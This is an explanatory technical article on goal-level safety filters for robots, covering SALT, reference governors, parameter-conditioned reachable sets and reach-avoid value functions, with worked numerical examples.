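# Modelling human goals as state variables for safety filtering of planning systems

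## What a safety filter does, and why one would filter goals

Goal filtering is a method in robotics for handling requests that a robot cannot carry out safely. Before the robot moves, a program checks the requested goal and, if the goal fails, searches for a similar one that passes. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) illustrates the idea with someone who asks a friend for a mug from the top shelf. The friend can tell that reaching for the mug would make it fall, and so offers a cup from a lower shelf instead. The paper's method, SALT (Safe ALTernatives), is meant to let a robot do the same.

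Safety filters come from control engineering. A safety filter checks what a system is about to do and, if that would lead to a failure, changes it as little as possible. Ordinary safety filters check actions, such as a steering angle or the speed of a joint, whereas SALT checks the goal.

### States, actions and goals

Control engineers describe a robot by its state, a list of quantities such as positions, velocities and joint angles. At each time step the robot takes an action, and the current state and action together determine the next state. Jeong and colleagues write this as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, where $f$ stands for the physics, and assume that chance plays no part. A policy is a rule for choosing an action from the current state. A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(s; g)$, also takes into account a goal $g$ that a person supplies, so a robot can use the same policy to fetch a bowl or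 a mug, depending on the request.

Engineers often train such policies by imitation. An expert demonstrates the task for a handful of goals, and a neural network learns to reproduce the expert's actions. The trained network accepts any goal, including goals unlike those in the demonstrations, and always returns an action. In one of the SALT experiments, a simulated car had learned to drive through a narrow passage to three points on the far side. When given a fourth point between two of these as its goal, the policy steered the car into a collision. Nothing in its output distinguished this goal from the three it had learned.

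Designers define a failure set, which contains the states that the robot must never enter, and a target set, which contains the states that count as achieving the goal. In the SALT experiments, a robot arm lifts objects from a table. Its failure set contains the states in which the gripper has closed without the object in it, and its target set contains those in which the object has risen to a given height.

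Safety means never entering the failure set, and liveness means reaching the target set, that is, finishing the task. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (Xue and Figueroa, 2025) requires only that the robot reach the target set eventually, while *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) sets a deadline. Neither property implies the other. A robot that knocks three glasses off the shelf while fetching a mug has finished its task unsafely. Safety alone is easy to achieve, as *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) notes, because leaving a robot switched off keeps it out of its failure set.

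### The parts of a safety filter

A filter has to check more than whether the next state lies in the failure set. A drone flying fast towards a wall has not hit anything yet, but past a certain point no manoeuvre will save it. The basic problem of the field, according to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), is that an action can look harmless now and still make a later failure unavoidable. Filters therefore use a safe set, a set of states, none of them in the failure set, that some policy can keep the system inside for ever. The drone is outside every safe set well before it touches the wall.

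Hsu and colleagues reviewed different kinds of safety filter and found that all of them have three parts. A monitor checks whether the system could still stay safe after a proposed action. A fallback is a policy whose only objective is safety. An intervention rule determines what the system does when the monitor rejects an action.

In one of their examples, a wheeled robot moves through a building without a map, using its sensors to build up a record of free floor space. The fallback is to brake. At every step, the monitor predicts where the policy's proposed action would put the robot one step later, then checks whether braking from there would stop it within a fixed number of steps, on floor already recorded as free. If so, the robot takes the proposed action; otherwise, it brakes.

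This robot provably never hits anything. The filter allows an action only if the robot could still brake safely afterwards, so the robot has a safe option at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to every step after that. Because the obstacles stand still and the record of free floor only grows, new information never makes a safe stop unsafe. The guarantee depends on the filter always being able to stop the robot safely, even if it never needs to.

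Braking is a switch: the filter discards the proposed action and substitutes the fallback. Other filters make a correction instead, and choose the permitted action that lies closest to the proposed one:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \lVert a - a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^{2} \quad \text{subject to } a \text{ passing the monitor}$$

The choice matters a good deal when a person proposes the action. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) compared a filter that takes over at the last possible moment with one that corrects the driver's inputs smoothly, in a car-racing simulator study with 83 people. Drivers felt more in control, more comfortable and more satisfied with the smooth filter, which was at least as robust. Both filters acted on the steering and the pedals.

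There are three main ways to build the monitor. Reachability analysis works backwards from the failure set to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. A control barrier function gives each state a number that is zero or above inside a safe set, and the filter allows only actions that keep the number from falling too fast as it nears zero. Predictive shielding simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback, much as the braking robot does, and accepts the action if the simulated run stays out of the failure set and ends in a state known to be safe.

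Each of these methods has a drawback. The computation needed for exact reachability grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Barrier functions are quick to use but hard to find for a complicated machine. Shielding tends to intervene too often because, as Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, it tests whether the fallback would be safe from the next state, even though the original policy might have continued safely without it.

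### What filtering actions leaves undone

Xue and Figueroa tested an ordinary barrier-function filter on a Fetch, a real wheeled robot. In one experiment, the robot had to cross a room while a person walked around trying to block its path. In another, it started inside a C-shaped cluster of obstacles and had to get out to reach a target. They ran each experiment five times, varying the robot's starting position or the person's route. The robot stayed safe in every run but never reached its target.

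Suppose a controller drives a robot towards a target that lies behind an obstacle. The filter removes the part of the motion that would lead into the obstacle. At some spot along the obstacle's edge, no motion remains, and the robot stops there for good. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that this can happen even if the controller would reach its target from any starting point without the filter. The filtered system may also circle. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) calls such cases deadlocks and says that engineers usually deal with them by adding a navigation layer above the filter.

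All this seems to conflict with a theorem in the review by Hsu and colleagues, according to which a perfect safety filter does not reduce achievable performance. But the theorem assumes that the designer chooses the best task policy with the filter already in place. It does not cover policies that were trained beforehand and then frozen, as policies learned from demonstrations usually are. Practical filters are also not perfect in the theorem's sense.

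The right remedy in the Fetch experiment was a better action filter, so the result does not prove that one must filter goals. Xue and Figueroa modified the filter to guide the robot along the edge of an obstacle, and the robot then reached its target in every run under three of the four test conditions and in 80% of runs under the fourth. The goals had therefore been achievable before the change.

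For some goals, changing the actions is not enough. Alongside safety filters, Borquez and colleagues define liveness filters, which change actions as little as possible so that the system reaches its target set in time. Their running example is a rocket with limited thrust that has to reach a landing pad within one second. Reachability analysis gives the set of states from which the rocket can land in time. Outside that set, no control law can guarantee a landing on time, and the only thing left to change is the destination, which the filter takes as given.

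When a filter keeps braking, it prevents the collision, but the person who made the request sees a robot standing still. They do not find out whether to wait, try again or ask for something else, or what else to ask for. Sometimes the goal changes by default. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that could not find a safe gap to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. The off-ramp may have been a sensible place to go, but the cars ended up there only because they had repeatedly failed to merge.

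### Checking the goal before the robot starts

Jeong and colleagues keep the form of the corrective filter but apply it to goals instead of actions. The person states a requested goal, $g_H$. The monitor is a number that the designers have computed in advance for combinations of situation and goal, treating the goal as part of the state. It predicts whether the policy, given the current situation and goal, will reach the target set without entering the failure set on the way. If the prediction is good, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, the program looks for the goal most similar to $g_H$ that passes, and the robot proposes it as the suggested goal, $g_R$, which the person can accept or reject.

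One attraction of working at this level, on their account, is that people can check a proposed goal more easily than a corrected joint velocity. Another is that the fallback becomes almost trivial. An arm resting above a table needs no emergency manoeuvre while the program checks a request; it can stay where it is. (The simulated car in the same experiments drives at a fixed speed and does not have that luxury.)

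A goal filter of the SALT kind is less general than an ordinary action filter. An action filter doesn't depend on the task, so engineers can design it once and use it with any policy, whereas a SALT-style filter is computed for one particular policy and must be recomputed if that policy is retrained. Its rejection of a goal therefore reflects what that policy can do, which may be much less than what the machine could do. With the Fetch's original controller and action filter, for example, a goal filter that predicted accurately would have rejected both targets, even though modifying the action filter was enough to reach them. Suggesting a different goal can thus work around a weakness that engineers ought to fix.

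Refusing a goal and suggesting an alternative begin with the same finding, but after a refusal the person has to guess what else might work, and they may guess wrong several times. SALT refuses only when its search finds no alternative, and the robot then asks for a new goal.

A safety filter also differs from asking a person for help. A well-known example of the latter is KnowNo, a robot planner built on a language model and described in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to produce a set of candidate actions that has a chosen probability of including the right one. If the set contains several actions, the robot asks a person for help. This works well when the robot is unsure which bowl the person meant, but it doesn't help when the request is clear and the robot is going to drop the bowl. The sets can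 also be too large to be informative, and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) warns that the robot then asks for help more often than it needs to.

Reporting uncertainty is different again, because being unsure of the next movement is not the same as being about to fail. Jeong and colleagues compared SALT with a monitor made of five policies trained on the same task. When their proposed actions differed by more than a set threshold, the robot stopped and asked for help. On the tabletop task, this monitor raised a flag in about 60% of trials, although the policy would have failed in only about a third. In the driving task, it missed most of the failures. Because the monitor compares actions step by step, it can raise a flag when the arm is already halfway to the bowl, and it doesn't suggest what to pick up instead.

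According to the project page of the CMU Intent Lab, the group behind SALT, the robot needs no supervision while it carries out a task once the filter has approved the goal. This saves the person a good deal of attention, but it makes a wrong approval more serious than the time wasted by a monitor that asks too often, because the robot will then fail with nobody watching.

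## The goal as a state that stays constant

SALT's monitor has to evaluate goals that nobody has requested yet. The simulated car's goal, for instance, can be any point on a line across the far end of the room. Engineers could compute a separate result for each goal on a list, but someone would eventually request a point between two entries. Jeong and colleagues instead add the goal to the robot's state and run one computation for the enlarged state. Control engineers have done the same with set-points since the 1990s, in a setting simple enough to work through by hand.

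### Adding the goal to the state

The augmented state $(s, g)$ is the physical state and the goal taken together as one state. Its physical part changes as before, while its goal part keeps its value:

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t, \pi(s_t; g_t)\big), \qquad g_{t+1} = g_t$$

In continuous time the second equation is $\dot g = 0$, and engineers say that the goal has zero dynamics. The goal influences the policy, but the robot's actions don't change it. The car's physical state has three components, two for position and one for heading. Its goal adds a fourth, the position along the line.

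A safety computation for this larger system produces a set of pairs, each made of a physical state and a goal. Engineers can fix the goal to get all the physical states from which the policy reaches it safely, or fix the physical state to get all the goals that the robot can reach safely from where it is now. A goal filter searches this second set.

Treating the goal as a state reduces computation less than it seems to. Because the goal never changes, no trajectory crosses from one goal's slice of the set to another's, so a computation on a grid is equivalent to a separate computation for each goal. To check their results for the car, Jeong and colleagues used a grid of 50 × 50 × 20 × 20, or one million points. Twenty separate grids for twenty goals would have had the same total. A single computation takes less work than many only when its result has a more compact form, such as a list of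 inequalities or a neural network, which can exploit the similarity between neighbouring slices. Such a form also covers goals between those on the grid.

### Reference governors

A reference governor sits between a person's request and an existing controller. The controller might keep a drone at a target height, called the set-point. A large, sudden change of set-point can push the machine past one of its limits on the way, even if the new set-point is harmless. The governor passes on the requested set-point when doing so is safe, and otherwise sends a different one that is safe to use. According to the survey *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016), governors appeal to engineers who have a good controller and don't want to redesign it. SALT likewise leaves the robot's policy unchanged.

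The governor literature writes $x$ for the state, $r$ for the request and $v$ for the set-point that the governor sends. In the terms used for SALT, $r$ is the requested goal $g_H$ and $v$ is the suggested goal $g_R$. For a linear machine with its controller running, $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bv(t)$. To test a candidate $v$, the governor predicts what would happen if $v$ stayed constant for ever. Ossareh (2018), in *Reference Governors and Maximal Output Admissible Sets for Linear Periodic Systems*, writes out the augmented system, which for an ordinary linear machine with a single set-point is

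$$\begin{bmatrix} x(t+1) \\ v(t+1) \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x(t) \\ v(t) \end{bmatrix}$$

The bottom row contains the zero dynamics. The 0 means the state has no effect on the set-point, and the 1 copies the old set-point into the next step.

The maximal output admissible set, $O_\infty$, contains every pair $(x, v)$ for which the machine stays within its limits for ever if $v$ never changes:

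$$O_\infty = \{(x, v) : \hat y(k \mid x, v) \in Y \ \text{ for } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots\}$$

Here $\hat y(k \mid x, v)$ stands for the predicted values, $k$ steps ahead, of the quantities that have limits, and $Y$ for the values that the limits allow. At every time step, the governor then picks the admissible set-point nearest to the request:

$$v(t) = \arg\min_{v}\ \lVert v - r(t) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } (x(t), v) \in O_\infty$$

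This full projection has the same form as a corrective action filter, with the set-point in place of the action. A simpler version searches only the straight line between the previous set-point and the request:

$$v(t) = v(t-1) + \kappa\,\big(r(t) - v(t-1)\big), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1$$

It chooses the largest $\kappa$ for which $(x(t), v(t))$ lies in $O_\infty$. With $\kappa = 1$ it applies the requested set-point unchanged, and with $\kappa = 0$ it keeps the old one.

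The two versions agree when the set-point is a single number, but may differ when it has several components. Suppose the last set-point was (0, 0), the person requests (5, 3), and the only limit is that the first component may not exceed 4. The full projection gives (4, 3), which changes only the component that broke the limit. The one-parameter version gives (4, 2.4), because it can only shorten the requested change. However, it needs very little computing. When the limits are linear inequalities, Garone and colleagues give a formula for $\kappa$ that takes a fixed number of simple operations.

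### A worked example

Take a machine with one state variable that covers half the remaining distance to its set-point at every step:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5\,\big(v - x(t)\big)$$

It has two limits. No step may be longer than 1 in either direction, and $x$ may never exceed 4.

If $v$ stays constant, the first step has length $0.5\,|v - x|$ and each later step is half as long as the one before. The machine therefore respects the step limit for ever if $|v - x| \le 2$. Since $x$ approaches $v$ without overshooting, it also stays at or below 4 for ever if neither $x$ nor $v$ is above 4. Together these conditions give the whole admissible set:

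$$O_\infty = \{(x, v) : |v - x| \le 2,\ x \le 4,\ v \le 4\}$$

The machine starts at $x = 0$ with set-point 0, and a person requests $r = 5$.

| Time step | State $x$ | Set-point $v$ sent | $\kappa$ | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 |

The governor changes the request for two reasons. It sends 2 and then 3 because a bigger jump would break the step limit, and this part of the change disappears as $x$ catches up. The reduction from 5 to 4 is permanent because 5 never becomes admissible. Someone who saw only the first set-point, 2, could not tell how much of the change would last.

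A rejected goal in SALT is ambiguous in the same way, because the verdict depends on where the robot is. In the tabletop experiments, the brown bowl passed from every starting state that Jeong and colleagues tried, while the red bowl and the red mug failed from some of them. A person can't tell from a single rejection whether the goal would pass from another state or fail from all of them, and the two cases call for different reactions.

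The example also shows why real governors leave a small safety margin. Deriving the set above required reasoning about infinitely many future steps, but a computer can check only finitely many. Starting from $x = 3$, a set-point of 4.01 breaks the limit only at the seventh step, and 4.001 only at the tenth. However many steps the program checks, some set-point just above 4 will pass and break the limit later. Engineers therefore require the final resting value to lie slightly inside the limit, for example at or below 3.99. Under mild conditions, a finite number of checks is then enough.

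Ayubirad, Akbar and Ossareh (2025), in *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems*, applied the method to an electrolyser, a machine that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Its hydrogen pressure should stay between 2.5 and 4.5 bar, but in simulation it left that range when the power supply jumped between 3 and 14 kilowatts. The admissible set, with three state variables and one set-point, consists of 190 linear inequalities computed in advance. The governor checks the requested power against them every tenth of a second. In simulation, the governor kept the pressure within limits, and the electrolyser produced more hydrogen than with a conventional low-pass filter, which slows every change of power, even harmless ones.

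### Why the old set-point is always safe

Suppose that $(x, v)$ is in $O_\infty$. Then the machine will stay within its limits forever if $v remains constant$. One step later, the machine is at the next point on that predicted path, and the rest of the path is unchanged. The new state and the old $v$ are therefore also in $O_\infty$, so the governor can always choose $\kappa = 0$. The one-parameter governor needs only one safe set-point to start. The braking robot in the previous section relied on the same argument, but its fallback was to brake, while a governor's is to keep the set-point unchanged.

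Storing the last accepted set-point is important. An early design, the static governor, did not store it and only scaled down the current request, $v = \kappa r$. Garone and colleagues report that engineers abandoned this design because it could oscillate.

The safety argument does not depend on the request $r$, so a person can change it to any value at any time without endangering the machine. In the worked example, suppose the person changes the request from 5 to 0 when $x$ has reached 3. The admissible set-points now run from 1 to 4, so the governor sends 1, then 0 at the next step. The state falls from 3 to 2, then to 1 and 0.5, and no step is too long.

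However, if someone keeps changing the request, the machine stays safe but may never settle. According to Garone and colleagues, $v$ reaches $r$ in finite time if the request settles, or at least varies slowly enough, and lies inside the limits with a margin. If a constant request lies outside the limits, the full projection settles at the nearest feasible set-point, and the one-parameter version settles at the nearest feasible set-point on its line.

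Arrival also depends on the shape of the permitted region. The usual results assume that the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. A room with a wall in the middle is not convex. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky, 2026) extends the finite-time result to regions made of convex pieces joined at their faces, though still only for linear machines, and simulates a quadcopter flying through a city.

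A governor can also work without an exact model. The method in *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen, 2026) keeps every model that fits a recorded set of data and tests each set-point against bounds that cover them all. Holding the last certified set-point remains safe, but Nguyen does not guarantee that the machine will eventually reach an arbitrary requested set-point. Safety therefore requires weaker assumptions than guaranteed arrival does. Because the bounds are cautious, the governor can reject a set-point that would have kept the machine within its limits under every model that fits the data.

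### Parameters that change from outside

A governor sets $v$ itself, so when it predicts that $v$ will stay constant, it can make that happen. Nobody can hold the wind or the drift of a floating landing pad constant.

Reachability analysis normally assumes fixed conditions, and repeating it whenever they change takes too long for a moving vehicle. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) therefore treats each changeable quantity as a virtual state whose time derivative is zero, and solves the enlarged problem in advance. While moving, the vehicle measures the parameter's current value and looks up the matching slice of the precomputed solution.

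The running example, Air3D, has two vehicles that both travel at 0.75 metres per second. The pursuer tries to get within 25 centimetres of the evader. Two numbers describe their relative position and a third describes their relative heading. The pursuer can turn at up to 3 radians per second and the evader at up to $4 + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the added parameter. The computation gives the set of states from which the pursuer can cause a collision whatever the evader does. As $\beta$ falls, the evader's maximum turn rate falls and the set grows.

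Borquez and colleagues represent the result with a neural network and use a method called DeepReach to train it to satisfy the equations of reachability analysis directly. Training took an hour and a quarter on one graphics card, hardly longer than for a single fixed value of $\beta$, so in this case sharing the computation across values of $\beta$ saved time.

In a simulated test, the evader's turning limit was 5 radians per second until an engine failure halved it, and a repair later restored it. An evader that updated $\beta$ began to turn away as soon as the engine failed, and narrowly escaped. One that kept using the original value continued toward its destination, reacted too late and collided.

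The escape depended on luck as well as on the update. When the failure occurred, the evader was in a state that was safe with a limit of 5 but unsafe with a limit of 2.5, so it lost its safety guarantee without moving and regained it only because the repair came in time. A governor never loses its guarantee this way, because it checks each change of set-point before making it.

The landing-pad example has seven state variables, six for a rocket and one for the pad's horizontal position, which is one more than exact grid methods can usually handle. The pad can drift by up to two rocket lengths either way. In simulation, a controller that continually read the pad's position and switched slices landed the rocket, while a controller that ignored the drift missed the pad. Each lookup still assumes that the pad will stay where it is. The method updates the assumed position with each new reading,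 which works if the pad moves slowly compared with the rocket, but it doesn't anticipate where the pad is going.

All the tests were simulations, and Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the sets the network learned. They leave for future work changes that cannot be expressed as a parameter.

### Making the parameter a human goal

Jeong and colleagues cite this work as their inspiration and replace the turning limit or the pad position with the person's goal. The equation $\dot g = 0$ is the same, but the goal enters the problem in two places. It determines the target set, which for the car is a circle of radius 0.5 around the requested point, and it is an input to the policy, so a different goal makes the robot move differently.

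This second role makes the slices less regular. Moving a landing pad by a centimetre hardly changes which rockets can reach it, but a learned policy may steer to one side of a wall for one goal and into the wall for a nearby goal, as the car did with a point between two that it had learned. Neighbouring slices can then differ sharply, so a network has less similarity to exploit.

The larger change is that a robot can propose a different goal online, whereas an evader has to accept the turning limit it measures. Jeong and colleagues therefore call the goal a virtual state during the offline computation and a "virtual action" during the online search. The two descriptions are compatible, as in a governor, because the goal is constant within each prediction and the program can choose which constant to use.

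SALT makes this choice once, before the robot starts, whereas a governor makes it at every step. In the worked example, the governor used 2 and 3 as intermediate goals on the way to 4, which SALT does not do. A version of SALT could send the car to an intermediate point from which the requested one becomes safe. This would make little sense for the robot arm, since no object on the table is halfway between a bowl and a mug.

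### Four meanings of "goal"

Work on robots and human requests uses the word "goal" for at least four things, and a result about one of them may not hold for another. Suppose a person at the table wants the red bowl.

In the offline computation, the goal is a state that keeps the value "red bowl" throughout a predicted run, and the computation determines whether that run ends well. In SALT's online search, the filter changes the goal, for instance from "red bowl" to "brown bowl". In both cases, the robot takes the person's stated request at face value.

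The goal can also be a hidden intention that the robot has to infer, for example when the person says nothing and only pushes a joystick towards the left side of the table. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as tracking a hidden state. The program keeps a list of candidate goals with a probability for each. It works out how the arm would move for each candidate, compares that with what the person is doing, and raises the probability of the candidates that match. A language model updates the list as the scene changes, so "put food in the oven" may appear after the person opens the oven. Earlier systems drew up the list once, at the start, which the paper describes as a special case of its method.

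Twelve people tried the system on a real robot arm. They finished their tasks about as often and as fast as with plain joystick control, but spent less time steering, and eleven of them preferred it to the alternatives. A rival system that acted on one guess at a time annoyed people by interrupting with the wrong goal. Fu and colleagues' program estimates what the person wants but does not check whether the arm can do it safely, even when the estimate is correct.

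Finally, the goal can be an unknown reward parameter, as in assistance games. An assistance game is a formal model in which a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows its parameters. The robot treats everything the person does as evidence about those parameters. The request for the red bowl might indicate that the person wants to eat soup, or that they like red. Even when the red bowl is safe to lift, the robot might bring something else if it concludes that this would serve the person better. A goal filter instead lets any request that passes its check go through unchanged.

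SALT uses this last idea in a limited way. Its similarity measure takes into account the person's purpose, such as drinking soup or sorting dishes by colour. But in the experiments, the program received the purpose as an input and used it only to rank alternatives.

The equation $\dot g = 0$ describes the goal that the robot has accepted, which stays constant until the program replaces it. It does not describe what the person wants, which can change without notice.

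### Where the assumption strains

Vague requests are the first difficulty with treating the goal as a constant state, because the computation needs one definite value of $g$. "Something I can eat soup from" is a mild case. It describes a set of acceptable goals, and a filter could look for any safe member, which is easier than finding a substitute for one particular bowl.

"Clear the table" is harder to model as a constant state because it stands for a series of goals, each constant for a while. Checking these goals one at a time is not enough, because a robot arm might put a bowl down safely but in a place where it blocks a mug. Planners that represent goals as lists of facts handle such sequences more naturally.

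A robot that is unsure which of two objects the person means could check both and start moving if both pass. But each check applies to the robot's current position. As the arm moves towards the bowl, it may lose its safe approach to the mug, so the robot would have to repeat both checks along the way. Uncertainty can also be a parameter. In another of Borquez and colleagues' simulations, a robot shares a space with a walking person, and the added parameter is the robot's confidence that the person is heading for a presumed destination. When the person swerves round an obstacle that is missing from the robot's model, the confidence falls, the region the person might soon occupy expands, and the robot keeps farther away from the person.

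When a target can move, whether the goal stays constant depends largely on how the designers represent it. The car's goal is a place, so if the person wants the car to come to them and then walks away, the goal changes. The arm's goal is the identity of an object, and the object's position is part of the physical state. If the mug slides across the table, $s$ changes but $g$ is still "the red mug". This helps only if the simulated physics includes the movement. It includes the mug sliding because the arm nudged it, but not another person picking it up.

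If a target moves according to a known rule, designers can add that rule to the augmented system. Ossareh does this for machines that run in repeating cycles. He gives each phase its own constant set-point, and the machine uses them in turn, so the set-point it follows changes even though every added state stays constant. In his three-phase numerical example, the memory for the admissible sets rises from 846 to 1,560 bytes. Garone and colleagues describe a governor whose set-point has a constant part and a part that fades away, which lets the machine respond faster.

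If the designers don't know the rule for the target's motion but do know a limit on its speed, they can treat the motion as a disturbance and prepare for the worst case. Because the target's motion can then move the system from one slice to the next, the slices are no longer independent, and fewer situations count as safe.

Goals outside the modelled set cause a different problem. The designers gave the arm three possible goals: a red mug, a brown bowl and a red bowl, so a teapot has no value of $g$. The network that judges the car's goals takes the goal as a single input, its position along the line at the far end of the room, which runs from −3 to 3. It cannot represent a point in the middle of the room. Its output for a position of 10 would be meaningless, but a range check before the network runs would catch the error. For objects, the robot first has to recognise that the request matches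 nothing on its list. In the corresponding case in Fu and colleagues' system, when the person's movements point away from every candidate goal, the robot stops assisting and leaves full control to the person.

### Changing the goal while the robot is moving

SALT checks the goal only once, but its monitor accepts any state, so in principle a program could run it again mid-task with the robot's current state and the new request. The robot would switch if the new goal passed, and could otherwise carry on with the old one. With exact predictions, carrying on would be safe because a robot that was on course to reach its target without a failure is still on course one step later. Much the same reasoning applies to a governor.

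The parallel is incomplete. A governor's admissible set covers the whole future, while SALT's prediction ends when the robot reaches the target. Keeping the old goal may also be what the person is trying to prevent, if they have just noticed that the mug is full of hot coffee. Unlike the car, the arm could stand still instead.

A further difficulty is that SALT's failure set can depend on the goal, whereas a governor's limits stay the same whatever the request. For the arm, failure means the gripper has closed without the requested object in it. Suppose the arm has picked up the red mug and the person now asks for the brown bowl. The gripper is closed without the bowl in it, so the robot has already failed under the new goal's definition, and an accurate filter would reject the request. The arm would have to put the mug down first, but none of its three goals is to put something down.

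## Computing which goals are safe and achievable

SALT's monitor checks the reach-avoid value, which is zero or below when the policy will reach the target set without entering the failure set on the way, and above zero otherwise. Jeong and colleagues took the definition and the software for learning the value from *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021).

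### Margin functions

The computation starts from two margin functions, which the designers write by hand. Each one attaches a number to every state:

$$l_g(s) \le 0 \iff s \text{ is in the target set}, \qquad h_g(s) > 0 \iff s \text{ is in the failure set}$$

Lower values are better for both. A common choice is the signed distance to the edge of the set, which is positive on one side and negative on the other, with a magnitude equal to the distance from the edge. The subscript $g$ indicates that both sets may depend on the goal.

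A row of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, is enough to illustrate the whole computation. Cell 4 is a hole. The failure margin $h$ is 1 in the hole and −1 everywhere else. The target margin is $l_g(s) = |s - g| - 0.5$, which is −0.5 at the goal and at least 0.5 in every other cell. The policy is to move one cell per step towards the goal and stop there.

### From two margins to one value

A run succeeds if, at some time step, the robot is in the target set and has not been in the failure set up to then. Let $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the states that the robot passes through when it starts in $s$ and follows the policy with goal $g$. The reach-avoid value is

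$$V_*^{\pi}(s; g) = \min_{\tau \ge 0}\ \max\Big\{\, l_g(s_\tau),\ \max_{0 \le \kappa \le \tau} h_g(s_\kappa) \Big\}$$

The inner maximum is the worst failure margin so far. The outer maximum combines it with the target margin at step $\tau$, and the result is zero or below only if both conditions hold. The minimum then picks the best step at which to judge the run. For a robot that starts in cell 1 with goal 5, the numbers are:

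| Step | Cell | $l$ | Worst $h$ so far | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest number in the last column is 1, so goal 5 fails. If the formula used only the current failure margin instead of the worst so far, the last row would give −0.5 and the goal would pass, even though the robot walked through the hole. With goal 3, the robot never reaches the hole. The last column is then 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the goal passes with a value of −0.5.

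Hsu and colleagues point out that checking safety and arrival separately can go wrong when the controller has not yet been chosen. A robot in cell 3 can stay safe for ever by standing still, and it can reach cell 5 by walking through the hole, so it passes both checks even though no single plan keeps it safe and gets it to cell 5.

The definition looks at the whole future of a run. To compute it one step at a time, one can split the minimum into two cases. If the run is judged now, its score is $\max\{l_g(s), h_g(s)\}$. If it is judged later, its score is the value of the next state, $s'$, or the present failure margin if that is larger. The better case counts:

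$$V_*^{\pi}(s; g) = \min\big\{ \max\{l_g(s), h_g(s)\},\ \max\{h_g(s), V_*^{\pi}(s'; g)\} \big\}$$

Since $h_g(s)$ appears in both maxima, it can move outside:

$$V_*^{\pi}(s; g) = \max\big\{ h_g(s),\ \min\{ l_g(s),\ V_*^{\pi}(s'; g) \} \big\}$$

This is a Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the value of its successor. For goal 5, we can compute the values backwards from the goal. Cell 5 has value −0.5. Cell 4, the hole, has value $\max\{1, \min\{0.5, -0.5\}\} = 1$, and this value carries back to cells 3, 2 and 1.

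### Why learning needs a discount

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its estimates by trial and error. Here it starts with a guess for every value, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and uses the results as new guesses. This works if repeating the process moves any set of starting guesses towards the same set of values.

The equation above does not guarantee that. Suppose a faulty policy with goal 3 stalls in cell 2 forever. The next state is also cell 2, so the equation becomes $V = \max\{-1, \min\{0.5, V\}\}$, and every number from −1 to 0.5 solves it. The true value is 0.5, because the robot never arrives. But a program that starts with the guess −1 gets −1 back each time and keeps approving the goal. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a one-dimensional control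 problem with the same defect, in which a false solution marks the wrong set of states as successful.

Hsu and colleagues repair the equation with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. SALT uses their version with the policy's own next state:

$$V^{\pi}(s; g) = \gamma \max\big\{ h_g(s), \min\{ l_g(s), V^{\pi}(s'; g) \} \big\} + (1-\gamma) \max\{ l_g(s), h_g(s) \}$$

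One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues for another step. With probability $1-\gamma$, the run ends immediately with a score of $\max\{l, h\}$.

The update is now a contraction, which means it brings any two sets of guesses closer together. Taking a maximum or a minimum with a fixed number never widens the gap between two guesses, and multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks it. Each round therefore reduces the largest gap to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so there can be only one solution. For the stalled robot with $\gamma = 0.9$, the guess −1 becomes −0.85, then −0.715, and is above zero after eleven rounds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this takes 110 rounds.

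The discount has a price, which shows up when the working policy walks to goal 3:

| Start cell | $l$ | No discount | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.49 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.50 | −0.21 | −0.47 |
| 0 | 2.5 | −0.50 | +0.06 | −0.44 |

A filter with $\gamma = 0.9$ wrongly rejects a goal that the policy reaches safely from cell 0. The last step of the calculation is $0.9 \times (-0.21) + 0.1 \times 2.5 \approx 0.06$. A filter with $\gamma = 0.99$ accepts the goal.

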